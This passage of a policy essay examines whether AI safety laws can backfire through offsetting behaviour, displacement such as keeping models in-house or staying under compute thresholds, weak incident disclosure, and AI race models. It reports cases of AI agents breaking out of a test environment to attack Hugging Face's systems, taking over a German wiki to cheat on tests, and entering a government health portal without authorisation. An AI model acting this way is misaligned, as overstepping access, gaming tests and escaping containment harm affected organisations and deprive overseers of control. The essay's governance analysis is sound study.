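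In the model, a company either meets its floor or leaves the market. If enforcement were poor, the specialist might fail to meet its floor after the developer had already cut back on safety, and safety would drop below the floor. But a developer that expected this would have less to gain from cutting back, because a less safe product would bring in less money.

The model also assumes that the specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. Laufer points out in the restaurant essay that a medical software company cannot easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying AI model. Such a company might look for a better supplier, but the paper's model has only one developer. It also doesn't allow the specialist to make the product less safe, whereas in practice adapting an AI model can damage its safeguards. A floor on the developer alone may therefore achieve less than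 the table suggests.

Most developers sell to many specialists, and a rule may cover only some of them. The equal-split example extends to a developer with two identical specialists, each with its own customers. With no rule, the developer supplies 0.50, because its work now earns money from both, and both products reach 0.75. If one specialist faces a floor of 0.70, the developer does best by cutting its contribution to 0.25. The regulated product falls to 0.70 and the unregulated one to 0.50, so the unregulated product's customers lose more.

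Having more specialists as customers also narrows the range of harmful floors. With one specialist, the harmful floors lie between 75% and 100% of the existing level of safety. With ten specialists, only one of them regulated, they lie between about 95% and 100%.

### Which AI laws look like the failing case?

To match the case where a weak rule is worse than no rule, a law would have to put safety duties on the companies that adapt models, put few or none on the developers, and require no more than existing practice. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois do not match that case, because they bind model developers directly.

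The EU AI Act covers both general-purpose models and products such as hiring systems. Its duties for the models already apply, but its main requirements for the products do not yet, so for now the Act is closer to a minimum safety standard for the model developer alone.

A closer match could appear once the product rules take effect. A company that builds a hiring tool will then face the full requirements for high-risk systems. If the underlying model carries no systemic risk, its developer will mostly have to complete paperwork, which sets no level of safety. Whether this arrangement could backfire depends on how the hiring requirements compare with what makers of hiring tools already do, and that will depend largely on the delayed technical standards. Complaints about cost would not settle the question, because in the worked example even the weak floor of 0.49 removes 97% of the specialist's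 payoff.

Older rules for particular uses of AI need the same check. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that policymakers designed many of their tools for AI systems built to do one task. When one company built the whole system, a duty to test it covered everyone whose choices shaped it. If that company now buys a general-purpose model and adapts it, the same duty may fall only on that company and not on the model's developer.

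A minimum safety standard can also become weak over time. If lawmakers set it above current practice but don't update it, companies may improve past it, and the standard could then start to lower safety instead of raising it.

All of this is theory. Laufer describes the model as "not a measure of any existing law", and Laufer and colleagues say that testing each possible rule in practice would be prohibitively difficult. The best measurements of a similar reaction come from studies of cars and medicine bottles.

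### Drivers and parents

*Offsetting behaviour* means taking less care because a rule or another party now provides some protection. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety features that the US government had required in new cars during the 1960s. These included seat belts, padded instrument panels and steering columns that absorb the force of a crash, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without these features. Peltzman compared actual deaths with an estimate of deaths without the rules and found no reduction. As Peltzman explains in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, drivers who felt safer drove more recklessly. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died.

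Even taken at face value, Peltzman's result is a case of futility, not backfire, because total deaths stayed about the same.

Later researchers mostly found a smaller reaction. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths in crashes. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but the protection from the devices far outweighed it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

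Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), had a cleaner test, because US states adopted seat-belt laws at different times. They used records of how many people wore belts in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. To check for reckless driving, they counted deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts don't protect these people, so deaths among them should have risen if drivers with belts became more careless. They found no statistically significant increase.

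Cohen and Einav did find that seat belts saved many lives. Each extra percentage point of belt use prevented about 136 deaths a year, so raising use from 68% to 90% would save roughly 1,500 to 3,000 lives annually, depending on the method, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536. Some earlier studies had linked belts to more deaths. Cohen and Einav's explanation was that people are more likely to buckle up when the roads are dangerous, which makes belts look harmful unless researchers allow for it.

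*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the original estimates and added data up to 2019. According to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications, the updated estimates show that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt cut deaths among people in vehicles by 5–9%.

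The evidence on child-resistant caps is more troubling. From 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required them on aspirin and some other drugs. Viscusi (1984), in *The Lulling Effect*, found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings, and that there was an upward shift in the rate at which children swallowed painkillers in general. Parents may have left awkward caps off, or put bottles within reach because they trusted the caps. Viscusi attributed the results to a general loss of caution that spread to medicines the rule did not cover. This resembles the example with two specialists, in which safety declines most for the unregulated product.

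Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission reached a much more favorable conclusion. Their report, *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, estimates that the packaging saved about 700 children from the early 1970s onwards, after allowing for the general fall in accidental child deaths and changes in how much medicine people used. The two findings are partly compatible, since Viscusi counted poisonings and the Commission counted deaths. A limit of 36 children's aspirin tablets per bottle came in at almost the same time as the caps, which makes it harder to tell what either measure achieved.

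### Why a full reversal is rare

Drivers who take more risks endanger themselves, which limits how much risk they will take. Laboratory studies that Cohen and Einav cite suggest that a belt prevents 40–50% of deaths among front-seat occupants in a crash. Crashes would therefore have to increase by at least two-thirds before deaths among them rose. Belts don't protect pedestrians, so any increase in crashes harms them, but far fewer of them die. Cohen and Einav count about 35,000 deaths a year inside vehicles and 5,000 outside. If a law took belt use from nobody to everybody, and each belt cut the chance of death by 45%, crashes would have to increase by about 65% before total deaths rose.

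Examples of riskier behaviour cancelling only part of a safety rule's benefit are easy to find. Essential Scholars (2023) describes research by Pope and Tollison on NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After the organisers required head-and-neck restraints, serious driver injuries almost disappeared, while accidents per race increased. Drivers raced less carefully but still kept most of the added safety.

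The developer in Laufer and colleagues' model has no such reason to stop cutting safety once it leaves the specialist to meet the floor. Without a rule, each unit of safety the developer withholds makes the product less safe and reduces the developer's revenue. When the specialist will bring the product up to the floor anyway, the product is just as safe whether the developer supplies a little safety or none, so the developer might as well supply none. A full reversal therefore happens only if someone else has a legal duty to fill the gap and the floor is so low that the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

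Lawmakers can prevent this without being especially strict. In the worked example, the 0.49 floor no longer backfires if the developer is required to supply 0.25, the amount it supplied before any rule existed.

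## Do rules push risky work out of regulators' sight?

*Displacement* happens when a regulated activity moves to a form or place that the rule does not cover. A developer might move its work to another country. It could also stay where it is and keep a model inside the company, train it with slightly less computing power than the law covers, or skip tests whose results it would have to report.

### Keeping models in-house

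Product safety law usually applies when a product reaches the market, and AI laws have inherited much of that approach. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how three sets of rules and one federal bill treat models that never reach the market. Companies often give their own staff versions of a model with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do.

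| Law or bill | Duties tied to release | Duties covering internal use | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Detailed report on each model with systemic risk | Safety framework, serious incident reports | For a purely internal model, officials mostly see a high-level description of company procedures |
| California's SB 53 | Public report on each new frontier model | Safety framework, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports | No definition of "extensive" internal use, no register of developers |
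| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California, plus registration of developers | No definition of "extensive" internal use, only covers models with a link to New York |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Ban on releasing a model that has not complied | Code, data and model weights on request | The ban cannot touch a model that stays in-house |

How far the EU's AI Act covers companies' internal use of their own models depends on interpretation. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Under one of its recitals, a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system that goes into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal use. They also read the exemption for scientific research narrowly, so that it would not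 protect a company using AI to develop its next commercial model.

California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that term. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day through February. By March it could be much more capable, even though no single change seemed large enough to report. The next quarterly summary would not include the underlying test data.

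The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know that the model existed.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies should have to report, among other things, how long internal models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model past its monitors. The reports would cover any model that does sensitive work, such as training or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too.

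Charnock and colleagues recognise that disclosure could create its own danger. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. The researchers therefore propose that companies publish summaries and send the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers.

A gap in a law shows where risky work could move, but it doesn't show that the law caused the move. Kwon and Casper analysed legal texts and did not measure how companies responded to them. Measuring that would be difficult because, as *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) acknowledges, outsiders have little information about earlier internal use.

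The state laws also give companies only a modest reason to keep a model in-house. Companies must publish a report on a model when they release it, but leading developers were already publishing similar reports before these laws existed. If they keep the model in-house, companies must still assess the risks of using it there.

Companies have stronger reasons to hold models back. A model that helps build its successor is valuable before it is released. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, with about 30,000 AI agents working on the main internal platform at any time. A company may also lack the computing capacity to serve a large model to the public, or want to stop competitors from learning from the model's answers.

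Fear of misuse is another reason to hold a model back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. This promise restricts internal use more than release, though Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check whether Anthropic keeps it.

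As with early releases, better evidence would be internal documents showing, for example, that a company cancelled a planned release because of a law. Rules can affect where companies release models. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. But it planned to release the model elsewhere, so the model would not be hidden.

### Staying under the line

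A *compute threshold* is a legal cut-off set by the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. Lawmakers find it convenient because a developer can estimate the number before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth as many, carries systemic risk. If 50,000 chips each completed 400 trillion useful operations a second, they would reach 10^26 in about 58 days.

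In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 floating-point operations. These included some models that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, many used considerably less, and the count includes the later stages of training.

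Anthropic might have kept its models small to avoid the law, or it might have become better at training them. A company avoiding the law would normally stop just below the 10^26 threshold, since more computing power up to that point would improve the model without adding legal duties. Economists look for the same pattern in tax records, where incomes sometimes cluster just below the point at which a higher rate begins. Models far below the threshold do not fit this pattern.

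Keeping models below the line would also have gained Anthropic little if even one of its models was above it. SB 53 counts a company as a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one such model. A commenter on the LessWrong post notes that Kaplan's statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, being above 10^26. If they are, Anthropic must publish a safety framework anyway, and keeping other models below the line would mainly reduce the number of reports it owes at release.

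*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports Anthropic's explanation for why most of its Claude models this year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. A company trying to avoid regulation by staying under a threshold would not usually ask for a lower one, so efficiency is the better explanation for Anthropic. The same may not be true of most other developers, which keep their figures secret.

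An efficient model can escape the rules as easily as one that a company deliberately kept small. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) instead points to the law's narrow definition of a reportable incident, which generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. Both explanations could be right, and if so, lowering the compute threshold would not be enough to get a similar attack reported.

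A different limit might cause a more worrying kind of displacement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that developers can make a model much more capable afterwards through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capability, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit barring losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

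Kaplan warns that limiting only the first stage of training could make developers rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat or pursue the wrong goals. The limit could then encourage the misbehaviour it was meant to prevent. This is a prediction about a proposal and is not yet based on any measured case.

### An old aircraft type and an off-balance-sheet loan

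The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a legal category can influence a product's design. Under US rules, a changed version of an existing aircraft may avoid some of the newer requirements that a new type must meet. In 2017 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the MAX as a change to a type it had first approved in 1967.

The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. To make it handle more like the previous 737, Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. Boeing also wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the FAA required it. A 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, cites a 2013 Boeing document warning that describing MCAS as a new function could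 mean more certification and training work. MCAS could act on a false reading from a single sensor, and many pilots did not know it existed. The software contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

The committee's documents connect Boeing's treatment of MCAS to the regulatory process. Nobody has produced evidence of this kind for AI compute thresholds. But the documents do not show that certification as a whole made flying more dangerous. Boeing was also rushing to compete with Airbus, and without any certification the design would have had even fewer outside checks.

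Banks provide a clearer measurement of displacement. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) examined *conduits*, separate companies that banks set up to hold loans and other assets. A bank with $100 of ordinary loans on its own books generally needed $8 of capital to absorb losses. If a US bank moved the loans to a conduit and backed it with a short-term liquidity guarantee, it needed no capital for that guarantee before 2004 and about 80 cents afterwards.

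By July 2007 the conduits held $1.3 trillion of assets, funded mostly by short-term borrowing. When lenders withdrew that summer, the banks had to bear the losses because of their guarantees. Only about 2.5% of the conduits' debt had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks had kept nearly all of the risk while holding much less capital against it.

There is good evidence that the capital rules influenced this. Banks wrote most of the guarantees in a form that kept their capital requirements low. Spanish banks, which had to hold the same capital whether assets were on their books or in a conduit, largely stayed out of the business.

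Even so, the study does not show that the rules left banks less safe than they would have been with no capital rules. Without them, banks might have held very little capital against every loan.

The Spanish approach looked at what the bank might eventually have to pay for, whatever the form of the deal. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose something similar for AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their rules would cover a whole company once, for example, its annual spending on AI research and development reached a set level. The company could not escape the rules by training a smaller model, keeping the model in-house or moving work to reinforcement learning.

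A threshold that applies to companies can still miss some risky developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliates, so a developer could not avoid them by splitting its business into subsidiaries. But a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales could train a very capable model and not be subject to those duties. A spending test would cover that laboratory, though it might miss a small team that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model. An expert report for California in 2025 recommended combining several measures, including capability and number of users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

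### Not looking

A company that must disclose what it knows about its products' risks may prefer to learn less about them. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed this in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product will sell for $100m if a test proves it safe and $40m if a test proves it dangerous. The two results are equally likely, and the test costs $5m. If the company has to disclose any result, buyers can take silence to mean that it ran no test, and they pay the average, $70m. Testing would also bring in $70m on average, but the company would keep only $65m after paying for the test, so it is better off not testing.

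If disclosure is voluntary, buyers who expect companies to test will assume that a company that reports no result is hiding a bad one, and will pay only $40m. The company now gains by testing, because it has an even chance of proving the product safe.

| | Skip the test | Run the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company must disclose any result | $70m | $65m |
| Company may stay silent | $40m | $65m |

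A duty to disclose helps most when a company already has the information, since buyers can then use it. Whether the duty helps overall depends on how much testing it discourages. Polinsky and Shavell also found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect if the company must pay for all the harm its product causes, even when it was not negligent. Buyers then have no reason to pay less for a dangerous product, so the company gains nothing by hiding its test results.

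For many years, US chemicals law worked much like the case in the top row of the table. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company planning to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit any safety data it had, but it usually did not have to do any testing. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety test data. This is consistent with the theory, but testing costs money, so many companies would have skipped it anyway, and the 15% figure does not measure how many tests the disclosure duty prevented.

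Other companies had run tests but hadn't reported the results. The Act also required them to tell the EPA promptly about evidence of substantial risk. In the early 1990s, the agency offered limited penalties for late reports, and companies handed over more than 10,000 studies and reports. REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, gives companies more reason to find out about risks, because they generally have to supply safety data before they can sell a chemical in large quantities.

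AI incident rules have a similar weakness. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report. In November 2026 an expert panel recommended cutting the deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A shorter deadline would speed up reports of known incidents but give companies no more reason to look for others.

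OpenAI has recently been slow both to discover problems and to disclose them. In one case, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and used it to cheat on tests, among other things. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) says company officials knew about this for weeks and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discussed it publicly on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it. This was a failure to disclose a problem the company had already found, and there is no evidence that a reporting law caused it. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

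In a separate case, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and another 30 to report it. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the second delay.

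Later in September, OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October, including two "critical" incidents that it had discovered or disclosed only months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI also began a review expected to last several months and notified dozens of affected organisations. The timing suggests that public exposure made the company search harder, which is the opposite of what the theory warns about.

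Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but redacted much of the evidence from the report published in November 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers had to rely heavily on its judgement.

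According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that the material was commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Neither reason involves legal pressure, and Anthropic had invited METR voluntarily. But a law forcing Anthropic to publish everything its reviewers saw might have made the company less willing to give them such deep access.

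OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to interpret because the two sides disagree about what happened. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of breaking its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the way it was done. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

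Neither account cites a regulation as OpenAI's reason for dismissing the researchers. The three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged staff from openly disagreeing about safety. If so, OpenAI could become less likely to notice problems, whatever the reason for the dismissals. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, but its list of recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR.

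Lawmakers can reduce the advantage companies gain from not looking for serious incidents by requiring them to monitor their models. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of frontier models for such incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company that failed to monitor would then be breaking the law even if it never discovered an incident. Someone would still have to check that the monitoring worked. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that invite them in, and the state's expert panel suggested that officials consider assigning auditors to companies.

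## What do models of an AI race say about rules, transparency and restraint?

A developer that publishes what its AI systems can do informs its competitors as well as the public. Charnock and colleagues worried that some disclosures would push competitors into copying a risky strategy. Nobody has measured how often this happens, so researchers have turned to mathematical models of an AI race. They make assumptions about what developers want and know, then work out what those developers would do. This can show which facts would make a rule help or hurt, though not whether real companies behave that way.

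### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has five ingredients:

- the number of teams, n;
- each team's skill, c, a random number between 0 and μ;
- the weight of skill, μ, which is high when cutting corners gains a team little;
- each team's safety level, s, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
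- enmity, e, which runs from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster whenever the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is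 complete safety.

More teams mean less safety, because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about what happens if it wins. More enmity also reduces safety, because it makes beating a rival worth more. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take every precaution, but five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, leaving a 60% chance of disaster.

The more surprising result is about information. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas.

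| Teams | Enmity | Weight of skill | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes fewer safety precautions to compensate. When everyone knows everyone's skill, the strongest team always wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. If enmity is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3 to be sure of staying ahead, so the chance of disaster is 70%. In the top row, two teams that did not know they were this close would have taken every precaution.

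Complete ignorance is always the safest case in this model, but real companies test their own systems and know roughly how good they are. A law requiring them to publish the results would move them from the fifth column to the last. This change raises the danger by nine percentage points in the top row, hardly affects it with five teams, and lowers it in the bottom row, where enmity is low and a team gains a lot by cutting corners.

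Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also found that revealing rivals' capabilities leads states to compete less if they discover they are far apart, but gives close rivals more reason to take risks. The effect of a disclosure law would then depend partly on how close the leading developers are when it comes into force.

### Punishing developers that skip safety work

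Armstrong's model has no penalty for careless teams. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a chance of getting caught. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize and earn a smaller benefit in each round. A safe developer pays for precautions, while an unsafe one saves that money and works faster but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings. An unsafe developer also earns nothing in any round in which it is caught. Over time, developers copy whichever behaviour earns the most.

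In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, and two safe developers each earn 1 unit per round from their share of the prize. Two unsafe developers would each earn 1.5 units per round if they avoided a setback. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would earn 3, because it would win the whole prize.

If the chance of a setback is 60%, two developers that both cut corners can expect a payoff of only 0.6 each, and both would do better if both worked safely. But a developer that cuts corners against a safe rival can expect 1.2, so corner-cutting spreads. Han and colleagues call the range of setback risks where this happens the dilemma zone. At this speed it runs from 33% to 78%, and a rule that enforced safe work there would leave both developers better off.

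When the risk is above 78%, developers are careful without a rule. When it is below 33%, developers gain more from unsafe work even if they all do it, and a rule would suppress work that was worth the risk. For a speed advantage of v, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/v and 1 − 1/(3v). The dilemma zone between them grows with more than two developers, because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

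The chance of getting caught does not appear in either formula. In one of the paper's short races, the prize is worth 100 per round and the ordinary benefit only 4, so losing the ordinary benefit is a trivial penalty, and a sanction would have to threaten the prize to have much effect. In a long race, the ordinary benefit and monitoring both matter more. If setbacks are unlikely in such a race, stricter monitoring can discourage fast, useful work and lower the average payoff.

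This is a real drawback, but it isn't backfire, because the developers still have fewer setbacks. Unsafe work would also probably be worthwhile under a narrower range of conditions in reality, because Han and colleagues count only the developers' own payoffs. Even their extension with shared damage includes harm to competitors in the race but not to the public.

### Stopping when a rival might not

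In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in this position.

Each firm improves its technology until it stops for good. As long as either continues, a catastrophe that would end both firms' profits could happen. The *hazard* is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. When the hazard is high enough compared with the profits from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

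Two firms that see each other's decisions immediately, and know that both are rational, always stop by a definite point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival will have no competitor gaining on it.

Fudenberg and Koh then remove both advantages. Each firm now learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay, and thinks its rival may be a type that never stops. *Trust* is a firm's belief that its rival is rational.

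One of their numerical examples is easier to follow if its unit of time is a year. Racing then carries a 63% chance of catastrophe in the first year. Measured in years of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever about 1.2, and stopping alone against a rival that never stops about 0.7. If news takes two years on average to arrive, there are three zones:

- **Trust below about 9%.** Both firms always race until catastrophe strikes.
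- **Trust between 9% and 17%.** Rational firms stop together if each expects the other to, but they race forever if each expects the other to race.
- **Trust above 17%.** Stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks as trust grows.

Faster detection can make things worse. The next table uses the same formulas to show a rational firm's expected payoff when it thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is rational.

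| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Stop on an agreed date | Race on until there is proof the rival has stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Race forever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year delay, a rational firm would rather stop on the agreed date than wait for proof that its rival has stopped. With a one-year delay, it would rather wait. Both firms reason this way, so neither stops and the proof never comes. Stopping first is still worse than racing at this delay, so the firms race until a catastrophe occurs. At six months, stopping first is slightly better than racing, because a rational rival would follow quickly. The agreement to stop together breaks down once the delay falls below about 28 months, and stopping first becomes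 better than racing at about seven months.

An inspection scheme that cut the delay from three years to one would therefore backfire in this example. The harm would be tiny if the 8% figure were accurate, because both firms would be rational less than 1% of the time, and otherwise a firm that never stops would cause the catastrophe anyway. The harm would be serious if both firms were willing to stop but badly underestimated each other's willingness.

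With a six-month detection delay, the chance that two rational firms race forever could be as high as 90%. Even with instant detection, it could be as high as 30%, so at this level of trust, transparency alone would not be enough.

### Hidden models

Real companies can slow down without stopping and speed up again later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own steady rate. In their model, danger arises only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. *Pacing* means keeping level with that research.

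A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and safety research moves at a fraction g of a firm's top speed. If firms start level with safety research, they cannot sustain an agreement to keep to its pace when the average hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, they can, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race regardless. Between these thresholds, they may keep pace with safety research or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

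If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, these cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, meaning that safety research moves at nine-tenths of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing gains a firm less. So faster safety research can make restraint possible at levels of danger where firms would otherwise race. But it may come too late, because firms that are far enough ahead of safety research would lose so much by waiting for it to catch up that they keep racing.

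Fudenberg and Koh next let each firm hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. A firm that secretly abandons pacing can then build up a lead before its rival finds out, and the lead grows with the hiding time. Whatever the hiding time, pacing fails if the danger is low and can survive if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, it survives only if the hiding time is short enough, so rules that reveal internal models would matter most there. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, as METR has done, could shorten the hiding time.

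Armstrong and colleagues found that information can increase danger, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model the problem is hidden information. The results are compatible because the competitors learn different things and can respond differently. Armstrong's teams learn how skilled their rivals are and choose a safety level once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. If they learn that a rival is close behind, they have a reason to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms start level, learn whether the other is keeping to a safe pace, and can speed up if it isn't. Learning that a rival has slowed down can therefore give a firm a reason to slow down too.

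A public report on an unreleased model could reveal both whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit and how its best model compares with its rivals'. Regulators might get more of the benefit of transparency by having evaluators confirm that each company is keeping to the limit, without publishing the comparison.

### One careful company or a limit on all

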